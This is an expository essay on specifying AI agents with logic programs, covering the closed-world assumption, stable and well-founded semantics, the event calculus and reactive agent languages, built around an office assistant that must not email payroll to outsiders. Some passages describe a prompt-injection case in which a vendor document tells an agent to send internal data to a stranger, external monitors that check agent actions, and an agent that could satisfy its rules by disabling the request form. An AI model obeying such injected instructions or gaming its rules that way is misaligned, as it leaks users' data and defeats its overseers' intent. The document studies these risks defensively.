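# Specifying AI Agents in Logic: Checkable Guarantees and the Limits of Closed-World Assumptions

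## What it means to specify an agent in logic

A logical specification of an AI agent is a set of formulas that states the agent's goals, the constraints on its conduct and its designers' assumptions about its environment. Gelfond and Kahl, in *Knowledge Representation, Reasoning, and the Design of Intelligent Agents*, use "agent" for anything that observes an environment, acts on it and directs its activity toward goals. This includes their own example, a program that controls paper production, as well as a language model that answers a company's email. Because the formulas have exact meanings, a computer can work out what they permit, forbid and imply. In favourable cases, it can prove that a particular bad outcome does not occur in any situation the formulas allow, which a sample of test runs could not show.

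Database systems and program verifiers have used logical specifications for decades, and researchers now apply them to agents built on language models. A proof based on such a specification is about its formulas, but the people who rely on the proof care about actual files, payments and emails. How far the proof applies to those depends on several assumptions, which are easy to overlook because specifications rarely state them.

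### The office assistant

Consider an office assistant, a program that may email a company's files to people. Its designers want it to be useful and to keep secret files away from outsiders. Their specification has six facts and two rules:

```
file(report).      file(payroll).
person(alice).     person(bob).
secret(payroll).   outside(bob).

blocked(F,R) :- secret(F), outside(R).
allowed(F,R) :- file(F), person(R), not blocked(F,R).
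```

The example uses a *vocabulary*, which *Herbrand Logic* (Hinrichs and Genesereth, 2006) defines as a set of names for objects, functions and relations, together with variables. The object names are `report`, `payroll`, `alice` and `bob`. Four of the relations, such as `secret`, apply to one object, while `blocked` and `allowed` apply to a pair. The example has no functions, but a function `manager` would build new names from existing ones, as in `manager(alice)`.

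A *ground atom*, such as `secret(payroll)`, is a relation applied to named objects, with no variables. A *fact* is a ground atom stated directly in the specification, such as `outside(bob)`. A *rule* derives further atoms from those already established. In a rule, `:-` means "if", a comma means "and", and a capital letter stands for any object in the vocabulary. Under the rule for `blocked`, the pair F and R is blocked if F is secret and R is an outsider. The rule for `allowed` lets the assistant email F to R if F is a file, R is a person and the pair is not blocked.

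Two more kinds of formula, goals and integrity constraints, refer to what the assistant has done, so let `sent(F,R)` be true once it has emailed F to R. A *goal* is a formula the agent should make true, such as `sent(report,alice)`. An *integrity constraint* is a formula that every acceptable state or course of action must satisfy. The obvious constraint here is that `sent(F,R)` holds only where `allowed(F,R)` holds. An assistant that never emails anything satisfies this constraint but fails at its goal, so an agent can meet a specification that contains only constraints without being useful.

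### Procedures, rewards and prompts

The formulas above are declarative because they describe objects and the relations between them, while a procedure lists steps. A procedure for the assistant might look up the file's label, look up the recipient if the label is "secret", stop if that recipient is an outsider, and otherwise send the email. Both would normally produce the same emails, but they differ when someone asks a question the programmer did not foresee, such as which people may receive `payroll`. The answer already follows from the two rules, whereas the procedure would need new code or a trial run for every person. They also differ when the company changes. If it acquires a secret file of contracts, someone adds `file(contracts)` and `secret(contracts)` and leaves the rules alone. Gelfond and Kahl call this property elaboration tolerance, which means that a small change in what one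 wants to state requires only a small change in the program.

The idea of directing an agent by statements is about as old as artificial intelligence. McCarthy's *Programs with Common Sense* (presented in 1958, published in 1959) proposed the advice taker, a program whose behaviour people would improve "merely by making statements to it". Its worked example is a man at his desk who needs to get to the airport. The premises include `at(I,desk)`, `at(car,home)`, rules about when one can walk or drive, and the goal itself, `want(at(I,airport))`. The program was to deduce `do(go(desk,car,walking))` from sixteen such premises, and deducing a sentence of that form sets off the action. McCarthy noted that procedures run faster and do not assume prior knowledge, but that declarative sentences have logical consequences, can draw on what the machine already has in memory, and depend much less on their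 order, which makes it easier to add more later. He left open the large problem of how the program would pick those sixteen premises out of everything in its memory.

A *reward function* works differently again. It assigns a number to what an agent does or brings about, and training adjusts the agent so that it tends to collect a high total. The designers of the office assistant could set a reward of 1 for each request served and a penalty of 100 for each secret file that goes to an outsider. The agent could still score higher by leaking a file if doing so earned enough reward elsewhere, and training may not teach it the penalty correctly. No number of served requests can offset the atom `blocked(payroll,bob)`. However, a reward can register that a slow answer is slightly worse than a quick one, while the two rules above give only yes-or-no answers.

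McCarthy considered an early relative of this approach, Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which adjusted the weights it gave to features of a position. He doubted that any scheme then available could discover something as abstract as the principle of "the opposition" in checkers. This proved a poor forecast of what learning could do. He also complained that nobody could improve such a program by telling it something. That remained true until language models arrived, because anyone can tell a language model a rule in plain English.

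An operator can write "never email secret files to outsiders" into the *prompt*, the text that the model receives before each task. The result looks much like a declarative specification, but no separate procedure computes what the sentence implies for a given file and recipient, and nothing outside the model connects the sentence to the action. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) calls prompts that carry such rules "Pretty Please" and warns that they guide a model without any guarantee. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) likewise calls the prompt a best-effort heuristic. A prompt can fail even when nobody attacks the system. *Ghost in the Context* (2026) describes how older text is summarized and cut in a long session, so that a directive can vanish, come back in a weaker form, or stay in view but apply to the wrong object.

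Prompts do have an effect. In an experiment reported in *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026), agents broke company policy in 286 of 300 runs on risky cases when their prompt contained no rules, and in 122 of 300 when it did. The experimenters had withheld facts about particular people and files that the agents needed to apply the rules, so the remaining 122 violations were not plain disobedience. A logic program without the fact `secret(payroll)` would also have let that file through. Prompts can also state policies that are hard to express as formulas. "Do not flatter the customer" has no obvious translation into atoms and rules, and *From Alignment to Access Control* accepts that a fuzzy policy of this kind can be enforced only probabilistically.

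### Three assumptions behind the rules

Rules like those of the office assistant became executable in the early 1970s. In the summer of 1971, Robert Kowalski, who worked on automated theorem proving, went to Marseille to visit Alain Colmerauer, who was trying to get machines to analyse French. They found that a general theorem prover behaves as a parser when the grammar is written in a certain logical form. According to *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond* (2022), their collaboration led in 1972 to the discovery that a set of logical clauses written in the right style is also a program, and that searching for a proof executes it. This work produced the language Prolog. Datalog, a smaller relative without function symbols, is less expressive, but its evaluation always terminates on a finite set of facts.

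The office assistant's rule for `allowed` contains the word `not`, but no fact in the specification states that Alice is *not* an outsider. Classical logic therefore leaves open whether she is one, and so whether she may receive `payroll`. *On Closed World Data Bases* (Reiter 1977, published in 1978) identified the assumption people make in such cases, which is that a fact not listed is false. Its example is a small table of who teaches whom, with four teachers and three students, in which teachers a and b teach student B. Anyone reading the table would conclude that c and d do not teach B, but classical logic cannot prove this of either teacher from the table alone, because a missing entry is not a denial. One could write out every denial, but in most domains the negative facts far outnumber the positive ones.

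Reiter's *closed-world assumption* fills the gap by treating a ground atom as false if it cannot be derived from the facts and rules. For the office assistant, `outside(alice)` cannot be derived, so Alice counts as an insider. The convention is natural for an airline's timetable, where the absence of a flight from Vancouver to Toulouse means that the airline does not fly that route. Reiter acknowledged that the convention "presumes total knowledge about the domain", a condition he thought most applications met.

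The closed-world assumption usually comes with two others, and *Towards a Logical Reconstruction of Database Theory* (Reiter, 1981) presents all three together. *Domain closure* is the assumption that no objects exist beyond those the vocabulary names, so someone who has checked `alice` and `bob` has checked every possible recipient. *Unique names* is the assumption that two different names never denote the same object, so `alice` and `bob` are two people, and the fact `outside(bob)` has no bearing on Alice. If the names were two mail addresses of one person, the fact would apply to both and the rules would miss it. Hinrichs and Genesereth find domain closure and unique names throughout deductive databases, logic programming and formal verification, and build both into the semantics of their logic so its users don't have to write them down.

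### Four conditions of a guarantee

An agent with tools (programs it can call to send mail, change a booking or move money) acts immediately, rather than producing text for a person to act on, and many tools carry out any well-formed call. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) describes a customer-service agent that cancels a reservation against policy. The call succeeds and the transcript looks clean, so nobody has reason to look for the wrong entry now in the booking system.

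Suppose, then, that the company wants to promise its staff that the assistant will not leak their salaries. A guarantee of this or any other property requires four things:

1. The property follows from the specification.
2. The agent complies with the specification.
3. The facts in the specification match the world.
4. The formulas say what their authors meant.

Any one of these can fail while the other three hold.

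The specification does not guarantee that `payroll` never reaches Bob. The assistant may send the file to Alice, and no formula restricts what Alice does next. She could forward it to Bob even though the assistant has kept every rule, the facts are accurate, and the rules govern the assistant's own emails exactly as the designers intended. A weaker guarantee does follow from the specification, which is that the assistant itself never emails `payroll` to Bob.

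The modest promise can still fail if the assistant does not follow the rules. Palumbo and colleagues give the example of an agent that is summarising a vendor's document and finds in it an instruction to send internal data to a stranger's address. If the office assistant obeys such an instruction, and no program checks the call against `blocked(payroll,bob)` before the mail goes out, the file is sent even though the proof about the rules is still correct. Their remedy is a monitor, a program outside the agent that checks each proposed action before it takes effect.

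Now suppose that the assistant complies, but Alice left for a competitor on Friday and nobody has recorded it. The atom `outside(alice)` still has no derivation, so it is false by the closed-world assumption, and the assistant may send her the salaries. The assistant still sends no secret file to anyone the specification counts as an outsider, but the specification doesn't count Alice, who is now one.

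In the final case, Alice is back on the staff, in marketing. All six facts are correct if `outside` means "not employed here", and the assistant follows every rule when it emails her the payroll file. Management wanted only the payroll department to see salaries, but the formulas do not express that.

The last two failures look the same to Alice, but they differ in the intended meaning of `outside`. Requirements engineers call an informal description of what a formal term refers to a *designation*; the University of Waterloo's *Terminology* takes the word from a 1997 paper by Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson. If the designation of `outside` is "not employed here", the facts about Alice in marketing are right and the rule is wrong. If it is "has no business seeing salaries", the rule is right and a fact is missing. The designation cannot be derived from the logic, so unless it is written down,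 there is no way to know whether to change the rule or add a fact.

Palumbo and colleagues state explicitly that their guarantee assumes the monitor intercepts actions before they have any outside effect, the facts it receives describe events accurately, and the policy represents what the user intends. The guarantee therefore does not cover unsafe actions that the policy permits.

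## How rules and facts determine a model

A guarantee first requires that the property follow from the specification. Checking that the office assistant may not email `payroll` to Bob requires knowing which ground atoms its six facts and two rules make true. A *semantics* defines exactly which atoms a set of facts and rules makes true. Researchers settled on one semantics for rules without `not` in the 1970s. They worked on rules with `not` until the end of the 1980s and ended up with several semantics, which can differ on what a safety policy permits.

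### Candidate models

The *Herbrand universe* of a vocabulary, named after the logician Jacques Herbrand, contains every object name and every name that functions can build from them. The office assistant has no functions, so its universe is just `report`, `payroll`, `alice` and `bob`. The *Herbrand base* is the set of all ground atoms. The four one-place relations (`file`, `person`, `secret` and `outside`) each apply to four names, giving 16 atoms. The two-place relations `blocked` and `allowed` each apply to 4 × 4 = 16 pairs, giving 32 more, for a total of 48. Some of these atoms are odd, such as `secret(alice)`, because the vocabulary does not separate files from people.

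A *Herbrand model* is any subset of the base. The atoms in the subset are true, and all the others are false. This gives 2^48 candidates, or about 281 trillion. A candidate satisfies a fact if it contains that fact. It satisfies a rule if the head is true whenever the body is, for every way of replacing the variables with names. Most candidates fail because they lack at least one of the six facts, but a great many remain. The set of all 48 atoms satisfies every rule because every head is true in it, yet in that model Alice is a secret file and the assistant may send `payroll` to Bob. The semantics therefore has to select the model that the specification is supposed to describe.

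### Rules without negation

Leave out the rule for `allowed` for the moment, so that no `not` remains. The *immediate-consequence operator* T takes a set I of atoms and returns everything that the rules yield from I in one step:

T(I) = { A : some rule instance `A :- B1, ..., Bn` has all of B1, ..., Bn in I }

A rule instance is a rule with names in place of its variables, and a fact counts as a rule with an empty body. Applied to the empty set, T returns the six facts. The second application returns the six facts and `blocked(payroll,bob)`. The third returns the same seven atoms, so this set is a *fixpoint*, a set that T leaves unchanged.

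Without `not`, a larger input to T can never produce a smaller output, so the sets only grow. Maarten van Emden and Robert Kowalski proved in 1976 that this process leads to the least fixpoint of T, which is also the least Herbrand model, the one contained in every other Herbrand model of the program. It contains exactly the atoms derivable from the facts by the rules. A machine that applies the rules therefore finds every atom that is true in all Herbrand models of the program, and no others. If the vocabulary includes functions, the process may need infinitely many steps, because `manager(alice)` leads to `manager(manager(alice))` and so on.

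The least model also rules out circular support. Suppose that a company trusts anyone for whom a trusted person vouches:

```
trusted(X) :- vouches(Y,X), trusted(Y).
vouches(dan,erin).   vouches(erin,dan).
```

T never derives `trusted(dan)`, because that first requires `trusted(erin)`, which in turn requires `trusted(dan)`. A model in which both are trusted also satisfies the rule, but it is larger than necessary.

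### Negation in layers

When we restore the rule for `allowed` and apply T again, the first step yields the six facts. At the second step, `blocked(payroll,bob)` is not yet in the set, so the rule for `allowed` fires for all four file-person pairs, and T derives both `allowed(payroll,bob)` and `blocked(payroll,bob)`. The third step removes `allowed(payroll,bob)`. An evaluator that kept every atom it derived would permit the email that the rules should prevent.

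There is no longer a least model either. In classical logic, the rule for `allowed` means that every pair of a file and a person is blocked or allowed. A model can satisfy this in either way for each of the three pairs other than `payroll` and Bob, so the specification has 2^3 = 8 minimal models, none of which contains another. One has the three permissions the designers expect. Another blocks all four pairs, although no rule justifies keeping the report from Alice. Lifschitz, in *Thirteen Definitions of a Stable Model*, calls the two kinds of minimal model "good" and "bad", and notes that the bad ones match neither the intended meaning of a program nor the behaviour of Prolog.

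*Negation as Failure* (Clark, 1978) introduced an early way to exclude the bad models. Clark's *completion* of a program turns "if" into "if and only if". In our example, a pair F and R is blocked if and only if F is secret and R is an outsider, and F is secret if and only if F is `payroll`. Further axioms state that different names refer to different things. Together, these imply that `report` is not secret and nobody is blocked from it, which excludes the seven bad models. Negation as failure accepts "not p" when every attempt to derive p fails, and Clark showed that every negative conclusion it reaches also follows from the completion. Kowalski observes in his work on legislation that people writing definitions in this style need to write only the "if" half.

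However, the completion again allows circular support. For Dan and Erin, it states that a person is trusted if and only if a trusted person vouches for them. This holds whether both are trusted or neither is, so the completion can't be used to prove that Dan is untrusted. Lifschitz finds the same defect in the usual definition of a chain of links, whose completion can have models with links that no chain supports. Access rules often have this form, because groups contain other groups and people delegate their rights.

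In *stratified* programs, recursion never passes through negation, so both difficulties disappear. Apt, Blair and Walker identified this class of programs in *Towards a Theory of Declarative Knowledge* and gave each one a standard model. *Classification of Perfect Models* (Apt and Blair, 1990) says that Allen Van Gelder also introduced the class. Hinrichs and Genesereth test a program by drawing an arrow from each relation in the body of a rule to the relation in its head, and marking the arrow as negative if `not` precedes the relation in the body. The program is stratified if no loop of arrows includes a negative one. In the office assistant, arrows run from `secret` and `outside` to `blocked`, and from `file`, `person` and `blocked` to `allowed`. Only the arrow from `blocked` to `allowed` is negative, and there are no loops, so the program is stratified.

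A machine can then finish each layer before the next one uses it:

| Layer | Relations | Atoms added |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | `file`, `person`, `secret`, `outside` | the six facts |
| 1 | `blocked` | `blocked(payroll,bob)` |
| 2 | `allowed` | `allowed(report,alice)`, `allowed(report,bob)`, `allowed(payroll,alice)` |

The machine derives every blocked pair before it evaluates `not blocked(F,R)`, so it never has to withdraw a permission. The result is a single model with ten true atoms and 38 false ones, and it permits three emails.

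The conditions `file(F)` and `person(R)` in the last rule restrict it to sending files to people. Without them, the rule would allow every pair that is not blocked, which is 15 of the 16 pairs and includes sending `bob` to `payroll`. Datalog therefore has a *safety condition*, which requires every variable in the head or after `not` to also appear in a positive part of the body. Hinrichs and Genesereth explain that a database system often has no fixed list of names, so without the safety condition it could not enumerate the objects for which a negative condition holds.

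### Programs that cannot be layered

Suppose that two departments each write a rule about releasing a file. Let `p` mean that the release is approved and `q` that the file is on hold. Sales approves whatever is not on hold, and security holds whatever is not approved:

```
p :- not q.
q :- not p.
```

Each rule makes sense on its own, but together they form a loop of two negative arrows, so neither relation can go in an earlier layer than the other.

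Gelfond and Lifschitz (1988), in *The Stable Model Semantics for Logic Programming*, deal with such programs by guessing a model and then checking the guess. Take a candidate set M of true atoms. Delete every rule whose body contains `not B` for some B in M, because by the lights of M that rule can never fire. Then delete the remaining `not` conditions, because M makes them true. What is left is the *reduct*. It has no negation, so it has a least model, and M is a *stable model* if that least model is M itself. For the two departments there are four candidates:

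| Candidate M | Reduct | Least model of the reduct | Stable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| empty set | `p.` and `q.` | {p, q} | no |
| {p} | `p.` | {p} | yes |
| {q} | `q.` | {q} | yes |
| {p, q} | no rules | empty set | no |

The intuition behind the definition comes from autoepistemic logic, which describes an agent's beliefs about its own beliefs. Gelfond and Lifschitz describe stable models, in Robert Moore's words, as "possible sets of beliefs that a rational agent might hold" given the program. An agent that believes only `p` can justify that belief from the rules, as can one that believes only `q`, but an agent that believes both has no rule left to support either. Dan and Erin stay untrusted under this definition because their program has no negation and is its own reduct. A stratified program has exactly one stable model, the one its layers produce.

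Some programs have no stable model, the simplest being the single rule `p :- not p`. If M is empty, the reduct yields `p`, and if M contains `p`, the reduct yields nothing, so neither choice of M is stable. Gelfond and Lifschitz originally applied their semantics only to programs with exactly one stable model. They thought there was hardly any reasonable way to choose between {p} and {q} when both are stable models of a program that treats p and q symmetrically.

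A ban on all unstratified programs would also exclude useful ones. A standard example defines a winning position in a game as one from which some move leads to a position that is not winning for the opponent:

```
win(X) :- move(X,Y), not win(Y).
```

Here `win` depends on its own negation, but the rule still gives a clear answer for every position if no sequence of moves returns to an earlier one. Baumgartner's *The Well-Founded Model* uses a small game in which some positions have no clear answer. The moves are from c to d, from a to b, and from b back to a. Position c wins because the opponent is stuck at d. The cycle between a and b produces two stable models, one in which a wins and one in which b wins.

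*The well-founded semantics for general logic programs* (Van Gelder, Ross and Schlipf, 1991) defines the *well-founded semantics*, which always gives a single model but has a third truth value, undefined. Van Gelder's method for computing it uses the reduct again. It starts by assuming that no position wins. The least model of the reduct then has a, b and c as winners, which is an overestimate because the starting assumption makes every negated condition true. Using this overestimate as M removes the rule instances for a and b, so only c still wins, which is an underestimate. Another round gives the same two sets, so the process stops. Position c is true because it is in both sets, d is false because it is in neither, and a and b are undefined because they are only in the overestimate. The same procedure leaves both `p` and `q` undefined for the two departments. Gelfond and Lifschitz report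 that if nothing is undefined, the well-founded model is also the program's only stable model.

### Several stable models, or none

*Answer set programming* makes use of the programs that Gelfond and Lifschitz had set aside. One writes a program whose stable models are the solutions to a problem and lets a solver search for them. Marek, Niemelä and Truszczyński date the first formulation of this approach to 1999. The office assistant can plan its emails this way, with `sent` for the emails it will send:

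```
sent(F,R)   :- file(F), person(R), not unsent(F,R).
unsent(F,R) :- file(F), person(R), not sent(F,R).
:- sent(F,R), not allowed(F,R).
```

The first two rules repeat the pattern of `p` and `q` for each of the four pairs of a file and a person. Together with the original specification, they have 2^4 = 16 stable models, one for each possible selection of emails. The third rule is an integrity constraint, a rule with no head, and it removes every stable model in which its body is true for some F and R. Eight of the 16 selections include sending `payroll` to Bob, so eight remain. Adding the constraint `:- not sent(report,alice)` removes those in which Alice does not get her report, leaving four acceptable plans.

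A headless rule cannot make any atom true. It works like a rule with a new atom `f` as its head and `not f` added to its body. When the rest of the body is true, the rule simplifies to `f :- not f`, which has no stable model.

For a planner, several stable models are a choice of plans, and having none correctly means that no plan meets the constraints. But a policy that decides whether an email may leave the building needs a single answer. Suppose that a monitor gets one stable model of the two departments' rules from a solver and releases the file if `p` is in it. Whether the file is released then depends on which model the solver happens to find first. If the monitor instead required `p` to be true in every stable model, it would refuse. But if it were programmed to release the file unless `q` is true in every stable model, the same rules would let the file out. A careful monitor should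 allow an action only if the permission holds in every stable model, and should block it if a prohibition holds in even one.

A program with no stable models is more dangerous. Hinrichs and Genesereth give the usual definition, under which a program entails a formula if every stable model satisfies it. If there are no stable models, the program entails every formula, including `allowed(payroll,bob)`. A single stray rule of the form `p :- not p` leaves the entire policy without a stable model, even if `p` is about booking meeting rooms. A monitor that checks only whether the policy entails the permission would then approve every email, so it must also check that a stable model exists.

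The same stray rule does less damage under the well-founded semantics. `p` is undefined, but the office assistant's original ten atoms are still true, so a monitor can refuse whatever is undefined and continue with everything else. However, this semantics does not reason by cases. If the company logs a file when its release is approved and also when it is on hold, both stable models of the two departments' rules include the log entry, but the well-founded model leaves it undefined.

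There is a good argument for accepting only stratified rules in a policy that just grants or refuses permission. Testing for stratification takes little computation, can be done before the agent runs, and would reveal the conflict between the two departments' rules. The database system NAIL!, which Gelfond and Lifschitz cite, prohibited all unstratified programs. Such a ban is too strict for a planner, but few permission policies need to define a relation by its own negation.

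### Named objects and all objects

All of these semantics choose among Herbrand models, in which domain closure and unique names always hold. Most logic courses teach a different notion of model, due to Alfred Tarski. A *Tarskian model* has a universe, which may be any non-empty set of objects, and an interpretation that assigns an object to each name and a set of objects or pairs to each relation. Domain closure and unique names need not hold in a Tarskian model. Hinrichs and Genesereth show the difference with the formula `p(a)` and the vocabulary `p`, `a`, `b`. Two Herbrand models satisfy the formula, one with `p(b)` and one without. Infinitely many Tarskian models satisfy it, including one in which `a` and `b` are the same object and one whose universe is the real numbers.

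Suppose the security team has reviewed everything named in the office assistant's vocabulary, so the specification contains `reviewed` for each of the four names. Under Herbrand semantics, it follows that everything has been reviewed, because "everything" means those four. Under Tarskian semantics, this does not follow, because a model may contain a fifth object that nobody has reviewed. *The Herbrand Manifesto* (Genesereth and Kao, 2015) describes a version of this problem that Genesereth liked to set in Stanford's computer science doctoral exam. Candidates had to say whether a set of sentences that entails `p` of every ground term also entails that `p` holds of all x. Most answered yes, which is wrong for the Tarskian logic the exam assumed.

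Hinrichs and Genesereth prove that the two semantics give the same answer when the premises are general rules without equality and the question is whether some object has a property. A company can therefore use either one to ask whether someone may receive a file. But a safety property usually concerns all objects, as in "no outsider ever receives a secret file", and the two semantics can disagree on such claims.

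Genesereth and Kao take the candidates' mistake as a sign that the usual Tarskian semantics does not match how people think. They argue for Herbrand semantics partly because it is easier to learn. A general statement is true if all its instances are, so students don't need a theory of universes and interpretations. When they wrote, Stanford had taught its logic course with Tarskian semantics for twenty years and then with Herbrand semantics for three. They report that students answered the same questions better and complained less after the change, though this is the teachers' own comparison of different years.

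Their technical argument concerns what one can define. Suppose that `p(x,z)` means "x forwards mail to z", and the designers want `q(x,z)` to mean that mail from x can reach z through some chain of people. The obvious definition, that `q` holds if there is a direct link or two shorter `q` links that join up, allows models with extra links, for the same reason that Clark's completion allowed Dan and Erin to be trusted. Genesereth and Kao add a counter, where `s(n)` is the number after `n`:

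- `qq(x,z,0)` holds if and only if `p(x,z)` holds.
- `qq(x,z,s(n))` holds if and only if `qq(x,z,n)` holds, or there is a y with `qq(x,y,n)` and `qq(y,z,n)`.
- `q(x,z)` holds if and only if `qq(x,z,n)` holds for some n.

Under Herbrand semantics this defines the chains exactly, because every value of the counter is a finite number of steps from 0. A Tarskian model may also contain values that can't be reached from 0 in a finite number of steps, and the definition can admit unsupported links at those values. Under Tarskian semantics, no finite set of sentences defines such chains for infinite relations. The same technique turns any safe, stratified program into ordinary sentences whose only Herbrand model agrees with the program's model, so in theory negation as failure is unnecessary. Genesereth and Kao still recommend rules for definitions, because people find them more natural to write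 and machines evaluate them more efficiently.

They concede that Herbrand semantics loses compactness and has no complete proof procedure, so some true conclusions have no finite proof. They reply that every proof valid under Tarskian semantics remains valid, and that a Tarskian prover may also run forever when a conclusion does not follow. For vocabularies without functions, such as the office assistant's, neither problem arises.

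Herbrand semantics is convenient, but it can also hide a false assumption behind a safety guarantee. Under Tarskian semantics, a prover cannot conclude that everything has been reviewed until someone adds a domain closure axiom stating that every object is `report`, `payroll`, `alice` or `bob`. A colleague reading that axiom could object that the company has just acquired a third file. Under Herbrand semantics, the proof doesn't need the axiom, so the specification has no line that would prompt the objection.

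## Goals, prohibitions and change written as formulas

The office assistant's six facts describe a single moment. Bob is an outsider and `payroll` is secret, and no rule can make either fact false later. But companies hire people and declassify files, and the assistant changes something each time it sends an email. A specification of what an agent should do therefore needs formulas about times, events and actions.

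### The frame problem and the event calculus

Attaching a time to a fact is easy, as in `holds(outside(bob),2)` for "Bob is an outsider on day 2", but carrying the fact over to day 3 is harder. If someone edits the report on day 2, we can't deduce in classical logic whether Bob is still an outsider the next day, because no formula rules out that editing a report changes his status. With 20 kinds of event and 50 facts that can change, a complete description would have to cover 1,000 combinations, and in most of them the event has no effect on the fact. The *frame problem*, which McCarthy and Patrick Hayes identified in the late 1960s, is how to represent the effects of actions without also listing everything they don't change.

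Kowalski and Sergot (1986), in *A Logic-based Calculus of Events*, proposed the *event calculus*, a way to reason about events and time in logic programs. They had in mind database updates and the understanding of narratives. In the event calculus, a fact that can change over time is called a *fluent*, and a fluent persists until an event ends it. Shanahan, in *The Event Calculus Explained*, gives a simple version with three axioms. Slightly simplified and written as rules, they are:

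```
holds(F,T) :- initially(F), day(T), not clipped(0,F,T).
holds(F,T) :- happens(E,T1), initiates(E,F), day(T), T1 < T,
              not clipped(T1,F,T).
clipped(T1,F,T2) :- happens(E,T), terminates(E,F),
                    day(T1), day(T2), T1 < T, T < T2.
```

Under the first rule, a fluent F holds on day T if it held at the start and no event has ended it since. Under the second, F holds on day T if an event started it on an earlier day T1 and no event has ended it since. The third rule defines `clipped(T1,F,T2)`, which is true if an event ended F between T1 and T2.

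Suppose that Bob begins as an outsider, joins the company on day 3 and leaves on day 8, and that the specification covers days 0 to 10:

```
initially(outside(bob)).
terminates(hire(P),outside(P)) :- person(P).
initiates(leave(P),outside(P)) :- person(P).
happens(hire(bob),3).    happens(leave(bob),8).
```

The rules then give Bob's status on every day:

| Days | Derivation of `outside(bob)` | Status |
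|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | he began as an outsider, and no earlier hiring ended that | outsider |
| 4 to 8 | none, because the hiring on day 3 ended his initial status | insider |
| 9 and 10 | he left on day 8, and no later hiring ended that | outsider |

An event takes effect only after the moment it occurs. Bob leaves on day 8, so he still counts as an insider that day and the assistant may send him `payroll`. Measuring time in minutes instead of days would shorten this gap.

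The program derives Bob's status on day 10 by negation as failure. It searches the record for an event that rehired him on day 9, finds none, and concludes `not clipped(8,outside(bob),10)`. This does not prove that nobody rehired him, and an unrecorded event cannot affect the result. If someone adds `happens(hire(bob),9)`, the program withdraws its conclusion about day 10. In classical logic, by contrast, adding a premise never removes a conclusion.

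Shanahan writes his axioms in classical logic, so he has to add the missing assumptions explicitly. In his example, the Yale shooting scenario, someone loads a gun, sneezes and then shoots. The victim should be dead afterwards, but the axioms alone do not entail this, because in some of their models the sneeze unloads the gun. Shanahan rules these models out with two default assumptions, that actions have no unexpected effects and that no unexpected events occur. For the office assistant, the assumption about effects has to rest on what the designers know about its tools, and the assumption about events depends on how complete the company's records are.

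The shooting example also shows a drawback of accepting only stratified rules. A shot ends the victim's life only if the gun is loaded, so `terminates` depends on `holds`, and `holds` depends on `not clipped`, which depends on `terminates`. The test for stratification rejects this loop through negation. The loop is harmless because each pass through it refers to an earlier time, just as the rule for `win` is harmless in a game whose positions never repeat. A test that ignores time would reject many sensible descriptions of actions whose effects depend on the circumstances.

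### Agents that make their goals true

The event calculus derives what is true from known events, but an agent has to choose some of the events. Shanahan points out that the same axioms can also be used to find a sequence of actions that leads to a desired outcome, given the effects of actions. This kind of reasoning, from a result to assumptions that would produce it, is called *abduction*.

*Abductive logic programming* defines the task exactly. In Kowalski and Satoh's version, in *Obligation as Optimal Goal Satisfaction*, an agent has a logic program P that represents its beliefs, a set G of formulas that represent its goals, and a set A of ground atoms that it may assume, including its possible actions. The agent has to find a subset Δ of A that makes every formula in G true in the least model of P ∪ Δ. This subset describes what may have happened if the agent is looking for an explanation,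 or what the agent will do if it is planning.

*Programming in Logic Without Logic Programming* (Kowalski and Sadri, 2016) describes a simpler and faster relative called LPS, a Logic-based agent and Production System language. Its kernel, KELPS, is LPS without the logic programs. An LPS agent stores its current state as a set of ground atoms and uses a logic program for beliefs such as the definition of `blocked`. A *causal theory* records which events start and end which fluents, and which events may not occur in which states. The agent's goals are *reactive rules* of the form "if antecedent then consequent", where the antecedent concerns the past or present and the consequent the present or future.

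Kowalski and Sadri's main example is a shop that must dispatch an order and send an invoice within three units of time, or apologise within five. A similar specification for the office assistant would be:

- **Reactive rule:** if R requests file F at time T1, then the assistant sends F to R at some time T2 with T1 < T2 ≤ T1 + 3, or declines at some time T3 with T1 < T3 ≤ T1 + 5.
- **Effects:** sending F to R initiates `sent(F,R)`, and declining initiates `declined(F,R)`.
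- **Precondition:** the assistant may not send F to R at time T if `blocked(F,R)` was true at time T − 1.

The reactive rule expresses an obligation, and the precondition expresses a prohibition. Kowalski has used LPS in the same way to write legal contracts as programs.

Suppose that Bob, who is an outsider at the time, requests `payroll` at time 4. The agent then goes through one cycle:

1. It compares the new event with its reactive rules. The antecedent is true, so it takes on the goal of sending Bob the file by time 7 or declining by time 9.
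2. It checks whether anything in the current state or the latest events already achieves part of this goal. Nothing does.
3. It lists the actions it could take at time 5, which are to send the file and to decline.
4. It discards any choice that the preconditions forbid. The state at time 4 implies `blocked(payroll,bob)`, so it declines.

The agent then computes its new state:

new state = (old state − fluents that the events terminate) ∪ fluents that the events initiate

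The only change is the new atom `declined(payroll,bob)`. In the next cycle the agent finds that it declined at time 5, and the goal is achieved.

The update leaves every other atom in place, so the agent doesn't need to reason about persistence. Kowalski and Sadri prove that the usual axioms of persistence are still true of the states this procedure produces. In *Database Updates in the Event Calculus*, Kowalski (1992) had argued that a program could run the event calculus almost as fast as a database overwrites its records. But by 2016, he and Sadri believed that the event calculus could not compete with overwriting in practical applications.

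Kowalski and Sadri put a time on every fluent and event and collect them all in a single Herbrand model, even though the running agent forgets its earlier states. The agent's task is to choose actions that make all its reactive rules and preconditions true in this model. Kowalski and Sadri prove that the cycle succeeds if the agent eventually achieves every goal it takes on, but they do not prove that it will achieve them. For example, if the mail server is down from time 4 to time 10, the assistant can neither send nor decline in time, and the rule is false.

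An if-then formula is also true whenever its antecedent is false, which gives an agent more freedom than its designers may expect. Kowalski and Sadri use the rule that an agent who sees a wolf while outdoors must cry wolf. The agent can make the rule true by crying wolf after it sees one, by going indoors beforehand, or by crying wolf all the time. Going indoors is sensible, but the same freedom would let the office assistant make its rule about requests true by disabling the form people use to submit them.

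The KELPS procedure never does this, because it takes an action only if the action appears in the consequent of a rule and everything that should come before it is already true. Kowalski and Sadri describe this as a form of incompleteness, since the procedure misses some models that make the rules true. The restriction also helps a designer worried about side effects, but it depends on how the agent searches and is not stated in the formulas. Agents that plan with the event calculus can find the preventive solutions. *Reactive Answer Set Programming* (Broda, Sadri and Butler, 2021) translates a version of KELPS into answer set programming, partly to allow proactive and preemptive behaviour. Anyone who makes such a change should check whether the old procedure was excluding actions that no formula forbids.

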